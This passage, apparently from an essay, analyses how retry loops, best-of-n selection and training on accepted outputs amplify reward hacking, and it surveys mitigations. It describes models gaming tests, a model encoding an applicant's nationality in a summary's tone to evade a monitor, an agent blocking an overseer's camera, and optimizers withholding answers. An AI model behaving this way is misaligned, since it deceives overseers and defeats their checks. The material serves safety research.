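A loop can avoid most side effects by testing candidates in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment, and releasing only the one it accepts. The shop can't measure actual sales this way, because they depend on real customers reading the description. It could use a model to predict sales, which is faster and affects no customers, but the loop would then select for high predicted sales rather than actual sales.

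When every attempt acts on the world, rejected attempts can do harm too. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that one attempt does a particular kind of harm, and $p$ the probability that it passes the check. The loop makes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the average number of harmful attempts per accepted result is

$$\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{p}=\frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

Here the same ratio gives the average number of harmful attempts, even if the check rejects all of them. Earlier it was a limit on the chance of returning an unwanted output.

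Suppose one agent session in 1,000 sends a customer a wrong invoice, one session in 100 passes the check, and the check rejects every session with a wrong invoice. The loop then makes about 100 attempts for each task the agent completes, so unless the attempts run in a sandbox, customers receive an average of one wrong invoice for every ten completed tasks. A stricter check that passes only one session in 200 doubles the number of attempts, which raises the rate to one wrong invoice for every five tasks. No published study seems to have counted the side effects of agents' rejected attempts.

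Earlier attempts can also change the results of later ones. A description that announces a last chance to buy may take sales from the following month, so the next description looks worse than it is.

### Selecting among short-sighted learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose behaviour changes their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. Training the recommender for immediate reward should give it no incentive to change its readers, since the benefit comes only later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still holds when an outer loop selects among the learners.

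Their main test resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous step and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Each learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. Training optimizes only the current reward, so the learner should learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues count defecting as passing the test.

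Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed. With population-based training as the outer loop, many learners cooperated, even though the rewards and each learner's own training rule stayed the same. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. In a second test, learners could make a later target easier to predict by making a bad prediction now, and the outer loop again led many of them to do so.

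The outer loop compared learners only on the last step of each interval, but a learner's reward at that step depends on what it did the step before. An established cooperator scores 0 and an established defector scores −1/2. A learner that has just switched to defecting scores 1/2 once, so the outer loop may copy it, but it then scores less than the cooperators. Cooperation can therefore survive even when the outer loop compares learners after every step. In Xu and Hubinger's button example, an agent might refrain from pressing because its choice is evidence about its predecessor's. The outer loop's selection produces similar behaviour without any reasoning, in learners too simple to represent the future.

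Two further experiments separated this effect from that of a longer horizon. A different outer loop, which trained the learners on their total reward over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, led to cooperation without any outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, and only with starting conditions that the researchers had set up to make it possible. Q-learning mostly repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated. Carlsmith cites this result as a surprising case of training that encourages a learner to optimize across episodes.

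Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. In both tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen without an outer loop. The exceptions were small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning run ended with the learner mostly cooperating.

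Context swapping did not work on a simulated news site, where each article shown increased a reader's interest in its topic and affected how often such readers came back. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers consider context swapping unsuitable there because the copies of the site drift apart and need different recommendations. They built the site so that recommendations change readers, so the result does not show how strong that effect is in reality.

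Nobody seems to have published a repetition of this test with language models. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. But a language model may cooperate because it has read about the game, while Krueger's test measures the behavior that a training method produces. A real repetition would train a language model on the immediate rewards in the table, with and without an outer loop.

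### One round of training

A loop changes a model lastingly when the developer trains the model on the outputs the loop accepted. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer draws many outputs, discards those that fail the check and trains the model to imitate the rest. Expert iteration repeats this with each newly trained model. Distilling best-of-n means training a model to write in one call what the loop would have picked from n samples.

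On the hard task from earlier, a third of the accepted outputs game the tests. Suppose a developer trains the model on them, and it then passes half the time with the same mix of honest and gaming solutions:

| | Gaming | Honest pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output before training | 0.05% | 0.1% | 99.85% |
| Output accepted by the loop | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Single output after training | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |

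Even without a retry loop, the model now games the tests in one of every six outputs, up from one in 2,000 before it was trained on accepted outputs. If it had learned to imitate those outputs perfectly, the rate would be one in three.

A second round with the same check wouldn't change the proportions. The loop would need two attempts on average instead of 667, but a third of the outputs it accepted would still be gaming. Once every output passes, the check can't distinguish between them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to give a decision and the reasons for it, and one check looked only at the decision. That check provided no learning signal in 137 of 150 reinforcement learning steps.

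With graded scores, the effect builds up over rounds of training. If each round trains the model to imitate its own best-of-10 perfectly, its single outputs match the original model's best-of-10 after one round, best-of-100 after two, and best-of-1,000 after three. If gaming outputs score highest and start at 0.05% of single outputs, their rate rises to 0.5%, then 4.9%, then 39%. The three rounds use thirty draws per prompt in total, but best-of-30 from the original model would return a gaming output only 1.5% of the time. Training between rounds removes the single-iteration limit that Demski saw in filters.

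The share of gaming in the training data also depends on how the developer collects outputs. Suppose half the tasks are like the one above, and the other half are easier, with honest solutions in 10% of outputs and the same gaming rate. If the developer draws 1,000 outputs per task and keeps all that pass, about 1% of the training data will be gaming, because nearly all of those data come from the easier tasks. If the developer instead retries each task until one output passes, 17% will be gaming.

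In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with simulated customers. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches for each product, and each model then trained on the pitches that most customers preferred. On new products, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. The customers chose immediately, so the experiment didn't test a delayed outcome.

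Picking one of two outputs can at most double the share of any kind of output. In a similar experiment with social media posts, the share of posts containing disinformation more than doubled for Qwen, from 1.66% to 3.97%, but fell for Llama. Qwen's training may therefore have added to the effect of selection. But if each test used one post for each of 1,024 news articles, Qwen's shares represent only about 17 and 41 posts, so the excess over doubling could be chance.

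### When training changes the mix

The one-round example assumes that training keeps the proportions of honest and gaming solutions among accepted outputs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this assumption as a baseline and study when reinforcement learning departs from it. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, with a check that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one question, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

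Because the questions share the model's weights, rejecting an answer on one question makes the model less likely to give it on the others, and accepting it makes the model more likely to. The effect disappeared when each question had its own parameters. Training on many programming tasks should therefore discourage `return year == 2024`, which fits one set of tests, and encourage a line that makes any test script stop early and report success. Larger training steps could increase gaming even when wrong answers were only narrowly accepted, but at every step size where training worked, the widely accepted wrong answer did better than the narrowly accepted ones.

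Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when gaming spreads. Let $q$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the changes to the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs. In idealized training with very small steps, $q$ grows when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

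The second term is never negative and grows with $q$ when the other quantities are fixed, so gaming that is already common tends to spread further. The first term measures whether changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour gaming over correct outputs. If the first term is negative enough, training reduces gaming's share even though the check rewards gaming.

In one language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits in a sequence, but the check covered only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint passed. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% gamed the check and 40% failed it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. If correct and gaming answers had remained equally common, about half would have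 been correct. However, gaming was already as common as correct answers at the start, and every prompt offered the shortcut.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether the accepted outputs are correct. If the check gives the same verdicts in a world where all of them are correct and a world where some are wrong, training produces the same outputs, gradients and weights in both. A monitor that sees only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. A programmer who knows about other leap years can still see that `return year == 2024` is wrong. In the digit task, the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the errors they found to correct the training. The final model got 95.2% of answers right.

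A more accurate check also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against a weaker and a stronger judge, then scored the results with a separate panel. The panel's scores peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge but were still rising when training ended with the stronger one. The stronger judge reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

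### Better models and worse audits

A developer who knows a check is imperfect might regularly test it on the model's latest outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how such an audit can go wrong as the model improves. Suppose an answer must have the right format and the right content, and a separate check scores only the format. The audit measures how often this check scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

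Early in training, most failures have a bad format, and a perfect format check scores well by catching them. Later, most failures have a good format but the wrong content, so the same check scores them as high as successes. If $q$ is now the share of failures with a good format, a perfect format check gets an audit score of

$$1-\frac{q}{2}$$

On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, and the audit score of a perfect format check fell from 0.92 to 0.52. Random guessing would score 0.5.

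A developer who mistakes this fall for a fault might retrain the check on recent outputs, using overall success as the label. Cieślak and Łubiński did this with an almost perfect check of whether programs for analysing heart recordings met limits on time and memory. Its score for distinguishing programs that met the limits from programs that broke them fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. In a best-of-16 loop, the violation rate rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. Labelling outputs by whether they met the limits didn't always prevent the damage, because recent outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding outputs from the original model to the training data prevented it.

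These checks were small classifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't test a check the size of a language model or train a model against a retrained check. Repeated training on accepted outputs could create the same problem, because it makes failures rarer in the model's later outputs.

### Whether the model becomes far-sighted

A model that games its tests more often after training on accepted outputs may still be myopic. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) argues that training a language model on its own outputs partly removes the consequence-blindness that comes from training on fixed text. In expert iteration, one model's accepted outputs become training data for the next. janus says the effect of this is unclear, both in theory and in practice.

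In each round, the accepted outputs are fixed before training begins. Each update rewards the model for matching them, not for making the next round easier. *simulator framing and confusions about llms* adds that changing a prediction to make later text easier to predict usually makes the current prediction worse. The model doesn't read its own outputs when it trains on fixed text, so the worse prediction brings no later benefit.

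Selection between rounds could still favour such outputs. If some outputs pass the check and also make the next model better at passing, models trained on them will do better over several rounds. A developer who trains several models in parallel and continues with the best acts like Krueger's outer loop. This pressure would probably be weak, since keeping the best of 16 models gives less than three bits of selection each time. By comparison, Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 learners, each with only one trainable parameter.

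Training directly on a delayed outcome is a more likely route. If the shop uses sales after a month as the reward, training rewards later effects even though the model writes each description in one call. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step gaming return when their approval signal depended on later results. The model might learn a habit of overstating battery life, or it might learn to predict sales and choose words that increase them, and the sales figures could look the same either way.

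None of the language-model experiments described here tested whether a model had begun to value later episodes. One could test this by offering a myopic model Xu and Hubinger's button before and after several rounds of training on accepted outputs. The button increases reward in the current episode but reduces it by more in the next. If the model pressed the button only before training, its horizon might have lengthened, but it might instead have learned to imitate cautious text.

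## Ways to limit the pressure, and what they cost

A developer can weaken the pressure in a loop by changing the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, the check, or the model's training. Each change either loses some good outputs or requires extra computing or human work.

### A budget for attempts

Let $\varepsilon$ again be the probability that one attempt produces some harmful kind of output. Since the risk over $n$ attempts is at most $n\varepsilon$, a developer who tolerates a risk of $\delta$ per task can allow

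$$n\le\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

attempts. If one output in 100,000 is harmful and the developer accepts a 1% risk per task, the budget is 1,000 attempts. The limit counts rejected attempts too, so it also suits agents whose rejected attempts act on the world. HedgeTune and the stopping rule for bell-curve scores look for the number of draws that gives good average quality, and a developer can apply this budget on top of either.

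The probability $\varepsilon$ that a single output is harmful is hard to estimate. A tester who finds no harm in $m$ single outputs can allow about $\delta m/3$ attempts and be 95% confident that the chance of any harmful output is at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in 10,000, the tester must check 30,000 outputs without finding harm for each attempt allowed. A tester who recognizes only half of the harmful outputs must check twice as many.

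A single figure for $\varepsilon$ also averages over tasks with different risks. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 carry no risk, and on the remaining one 10% of outputs are harmful. The average rate is 0.1%, so a 1% tolerance allows ten attempts. The average risk per task is then 0.65%, within the tolerance, but the risk on the one risky task is 65%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* makes the similar point that, with scoring errors, it may be impossible to know how many draws are too many, especially for a single prompt. If the loop also feeds errors back, the tester has to examine whole runs instead of single outputs.

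On the hard task from earlier, where 0.1% of attempts are honest solutions and 0.05% game the tests, a budget has these effects:

| Maximum attempts | Honest solution | Gaming solution | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| 667 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

In every row, a third of the accepted solutions are gaming. For a single task like this, the budget replaces some solutions, good and bad, with visible failures, but it doesn't make an accepted solution more trustworthy. Over a mixed set of tasks, it does make accepted solutions more trustworthy on average, because the later attempts it cuts go mostly to tasks the model usually gets wrong.

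### Reporting failure and counting attempts

*ImpossibleBench* found that GPT-5 and o3 gamed tests much less when they could stop and ask for a person. A retry loop can easily cancel that benefit by treating "this task is impossible" as a failed attempt, so it has to accept such a report as a final answer. Suppose an agent facing an impossible task stops honestly 90% of the time and games the tests 10% of the time. If the loop discards the honest reports and tries up to ten times, it returns a gamed solution in 65% of runs.

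Accepting an agent's first report that a task is impossible loses some solvable tasks. If the agent wrongly gives up on 20% of them, asking a fresh session to confirm each report cuts that to 4%, provided the errors are independent. But the second session also gives the agent another chance to game the impossible tasks, which raises the gaming rate on those from 10% to 19%.

Disclosing the number of attempts helps the recipient judge the result, though it doesn't reduce the pressure. In the simplified Llama example, the tests accept 25% of wrong solutions. A solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one that passes the same tests on the third attempt is correct only 42% of the time, so the recipient needs the count to tell how reliable a solution is.

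The number of attempts is easy to report, though a count taken from a log of turns can be too low. Nobody seems to have tested whether users who see an accurate count make better decisions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposes weakening the selection itself. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor then worked, announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected score, while a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution, such as a model's ordinary outputs.

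*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. The threshold is the lowest score $M$ for which

$$P(\text{score}>M)\le q$$

where $P$ is the base distribution. Outputs above the threshold keep their relative probabilities. If they make up less than $q$, outputs tied at the threshold fill the rest in proportion to their base probabilities.

No output therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution and $c(y)$ for the harm done by output $y$, which must not be negative, we can multiply $Q(y)\le P(y)/q$ by $c(y)$ and add up over all outputs:

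$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]$$

Suppose a model writes database commands, and one command in a million destroys data worth \$1 million, for an average loss of \$1 per command. Sampling at random from the top-scoring 1% of commands ($q=1\%$) keeps the average loss to at most \$100, whatever the score rewards. If destructive commands scored highest, a perfect maximizer would lose \$1 million every time.

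Best-of-100 also makes no output more than 100 times as likely, but the quantilizer's outputs rank slightly higher on average, at the 99.5th percentile compared with about the 99th. With a quantilizer, a developer can also draw many more samples to locate the top 1% accurately without increasing the pressure. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n works this way.

The cap is a problem when good outputs are rarer than $q$. On the hard task above, only 0.15% of outputs pass the tests. A quantilizer with $q=1\%$ returns an honest solution 10% of the time, a gaming solution 5% of the time and failing code 85% of the time. Lowering $q$ to 0.15% gets rid of the failing code, but then a third of the outputs game the tests, the same share as with unlimited retries. A quantilizer suits tasks that the model already does well fairly often and where the main worry is a rare disaster.

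The bound is also only as good as the base distribution. If the model's ordinary outputs cost \$1,000 on average, a limit of \$100,000 isn't reassuring. The limit applies to each output separately, so the expected damage adds up over a thousand tasks.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods assume that a very high score on an unusual output is probably an error.

The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, called InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the distribution

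$$\pi_\beta(y)=\pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's ordinary distribution, $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ get probability zero. Above it, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially.

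If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, then $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the largest multiplier is 10. If 0.05% of the model's outputs game the score, and those outputs score highest, the program returns one at most 0.5% of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-1,000 would return one 39% of the time.

The program first draws $N$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a batch of answers, accepts each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. In the experiments, it used ordinary best-of-n if it accepted none.

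InferenceTimePessimism's main advantage is that it sets the degree of caution, $\beta$, separately from the number of samples. In best-of-n, $n$ controls both, so drawing more samples to find good answers also increases exposure to scoring errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that for any fixed $\beta$, InferenceTimePessimism has a worst-case guarantee that more samples can't weaken. With the best settings, its worst-case loss is at most proportional to the reward model's typical error, $\varepsilon_{RM}$, while best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_{RM}^{2/3}$ even with the best possible $n$. If the error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, these two quantities are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring other factors.

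The measured gains are less consistent. The main experiments used 8,192 draws per question and reported the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer. These are some of the results for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, with the smallest and largest of four reward models:

| Test questions | Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Smallest | −5.6% | +0.9% |
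| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Largest | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Smallest | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Largest | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $n$ fixed at a very large value. A developer who could tune $n$ just as well would gain less from switching to that method.

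Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too conservative because it holds back all unlikely answers in the same way, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly (Adam Block worked on both papers). They propose lowering individual scores instead.

Their method, which they call caution, trains a small second network on ordinary answers to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. The training needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels. On familiar answers the network's predictions are accurate, and on unusual ones they are worse. The program subtracts the prediction error from the reward model's score:

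$$\text{cautious score}=\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

Here $\alpha(y)$ is the squared prediction error and $\lambda$ is now the weight on caution. The loop then runs ordinary best-of-n with the new score.

Yu and colleagues tested it with up to 512 samples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The second network learned only from GSM8K training questions.

| Accuracy with 512 draws | Reward model | Caution score only | Both |
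|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning puzzles | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of draws grew. With both scores, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%, a slight decline, though the paper describes this result as steady improvement.

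On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so those results are stronger evidence of how badly the reward model failed than of how to combine the scores. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the required format, and the cautious score moved it to 996th place. Answers in the usual format are more familiar to the second network, so format may be a large part of what it detects.

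Larger versions of the second network reproduced the representations more accurately but selected worse answers, apparently because they had also become good at predicting unusual ones. Using a second network takes about as much extra computation as scoring each answer a second time.

Both pessimistic methods protect against errors in the far tail of the scores, where large searches go wrong, but they don't help against common mistakes. If a model often writes `return year == 2024`, the line is familiar and keeps its high score. A legitimate solution that takes an unusual approach loses points, because both methods penalize good outliers along with bad ones.

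### Better checks

Held-out tests are most useful when the loop can't retry against them. Take the earlier check that accepts 5% of wrong answers, with a single-attempt accuracy of 1% and no limit on attempts, and add held-out tests that catch 80% of the false passes and reject nothing correct:

| Use of the held-out tests | Correct | Wrong, accepted | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 83% | 0% |
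| Once, at the end | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Retry after every rejection | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the last two rows, half of the accepted answers are correct. Retrying produces more correct answers but also triples the number of wrong answers that reach the user. A developer who wants to reuse held-out tests many times can limit what each result reveals, as the reusable holdout does.

Coding agents are an obvious choice for writing these tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 real command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and asked for complete test suites. To measure the suites, the researchers made an average of 74 altered versions of each program, called mutants, each breaking one requirement. For example, one specification requires a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignores the second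 file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it.

| Agent | Mutants caught | Tests that the original program passes | Reference tests its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
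| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate exercise in which the agents wrote programs from the same specifications. They were much better at building the software than at writing tests that expose its faults. A more precise specification probably wouldn't solve this, since letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

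These figures don't mean that an agent's tests miss half of all bugs, because the researchers made most mutants so specific that only one of the reference tests catches each, and real bugs often break more than one thing. On the other hand, the specifications were far more detailed than usual. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of mutants when working from the researchers' specification and 4.0% from the documentation.

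Combining test suites helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's suite alone caught 54% of the mutants, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. If the three agents had missed mutants independently, only about 18% would have escaped all three suites, but 41% did, so the agents largely miss the same mutants.

Invalid tests also cause problems for a retry loop. At Opus's rate, a suite of 600 tests would contain about 23 that the original program fails. The benchmark removes such tests before counting the mutants, but a developer of new software has no original program to compare against. A loop that requires all 600 tests to pass would reject the correct program and keep trying until it found one that passed the invalid tests too.

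Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at this second kind of error more directly in *SpecGuardBench*. In each of 291 tasks, an agent got one written requirement and a working program from a real project, and wrote checks for that requirement. The researchers ran the checks on the original program, a version that violated the requirement, and at least one valid alternative that differed in ways the requirement didn't restrict. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected only the violating version.

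| Agent | Rejected the violation | Rejected a valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

No agent was faithful on more than 63% of the tasks. The violations were difficult ones, since all of them had passed the project's existing tests. Codex's checks accept about 77% of valid programs and 18% of these violations. If programs met a requirement half of the time, a loop using those checks would raise the share to roughly 81% of accepted programs, still leaving nearly one in five wrong.

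Most of the false alarms came from checks that demanded details of the program the agent had been shown. To test this, Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version instead of the working one. Although the agents were told to follow the written requirement, their faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation in 33% of tasks, down from 66%.

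A coding agent that writes a program and then its tests is in much the same position, because its own code may be the faulty version. Having a separate session write the tests from the specification, before any code exists, prevents the code from influencing the tests. It doesn't remove the blind spots that different agents share, and it costs more. In *TestSuiteBench*, a test suite from Claude Opus 5 took 37 minutes and cost \$10.56 on average, compared with 12 minutes and \$2.18 for GPT-6 Astra.

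### Demanding an answer from a random subset

A stricter acceptance rule can also protect against an optimizer that may prefer some acceptable answers for harmful reasons. Suppose a request has $S$ acceptable answers, of which $D$ are dangerous. The user picks a random subset containing one in every $k$ possible answers and accepts only acceptable answers from it. The chance that the subset contains any dangerous answer is at most $D/k$, and the chance that it contains no acceptable answer is at most about $k/S$. The method is safe and workable if $k$ is much larger than $D$ and much smaller than $S$.

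With a trillion acceptable answers, a thousand dangerous ones and $k$ equal to a million, the chance that the subset contains a dangerous answer is at most 0.1%, and about a million acceptable answers remain. The user can define the subset without listing it by choosing a random hash function, which turns any text into one of a million possible values, and accepting only answers whose value is 0. Checking an answer is quick, but finding one may be much harder than before.

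Lowering $k$ after the optimizer reports finding no answer is dangerous, because the optimizer may be withholding safe answers until the subset is large enough to include a dangerous one. In the example, lowering $k$ to 1,000 raises the chance of including a dangerous answer to about 63%. Keeping $k$ the same and drawing a new subset after each refusal isn't safe either. Each draw has up to a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous answer, so after 700 refusals the total chance could be about 50%. The method therefore also needs a fixed limit on retries.

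The protection is only mathematical so far, and nobody knows how to count $S$ and $D$ for a realistic request. $D$ also has to include every variant of a dangerous answer. If adding a comment to a program changes its hash, an optimizer can try different comments until one produces a suitable hash.

The random demand doesn't help with an ordinary loop around a myopic model, because it rejects honest and gaming solutions equally often. A third of the accepted solutions on the hard task would still be gaming, and the loop would need 667 million attempts instead of 667. The method is meant for systems that deliberately choose a particular answer.

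### Keeping results out of the reward

MONA, the myopic training method of Farquhar and colleagues, changes the model instead of the loop. They tried it in two other settings besides the test-writing experiment.

In the loan task, the model summarized each application and then made its decision using only that summary, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and matched nationality every time, so the model could score higher by hinting at nationality in the summary. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to do this without alerting the monitor. The summary was positive for a Welsh applicant whose loan the data favoured, but full of doubts for an English applicant with the same finances. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and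 changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

The monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information in the summary's tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

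The other setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, which ended the episode when the camera saw it. But the agent could block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. An agent that optimized only one step ahead, with good guidance from the overseer, pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, a one-step agent failed more often, and a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

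By design, MONA gives up some measured reward. In the loan task, that reward came from discrimination, so losing it was intended. In other tasks, MONA could lose a good strategy that no overseer would have recognized. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. MONA also needs an overseer and steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

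The overseer's estimates of how useful each step is must not depend on observed results. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, used in the main experiments, the overseer judges how useful the step looks, assuming the agent will carry on. At the other extreme, an overseer who watches the whole episode and scores each step by the final result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

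A retry loop can reintroduce selection on the final result, which MONA keeps out of training. Suppose a model trained with MONA writes thorough tests in 98% of runs and weak ones in 2%. Its code passes thorough tests 1% of the time and weak ones 95% of the time. If a loop reruns the whole episode until the code passes, 66% of the accepted runs will have weak tests. The model still has no incentive to write weak tests in the first step to help itself in the second, but the loop favours them because it selects both steps together based on whether the code passes.

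The loop can avoid this by keeping the first set of tests and resampling only the code. Weak tests then stay at 2% of all runs. But the loop needs about 100 attempts on average to pass a thorough set. If it stops after ten, most runs with thorough tests end in a reported failure, while nearly all those with weak tests succeed, so about 18% of the accepted runs would have weak tests. Choosing each step by the overseer's estimate would keep the final result out of the selection entirely, but a large best-of-n search over those estimates would favour steps that look more useful than they are. Context swapping is limited in a similar way, because it also changes the incentives during training, not what a later loop selects.
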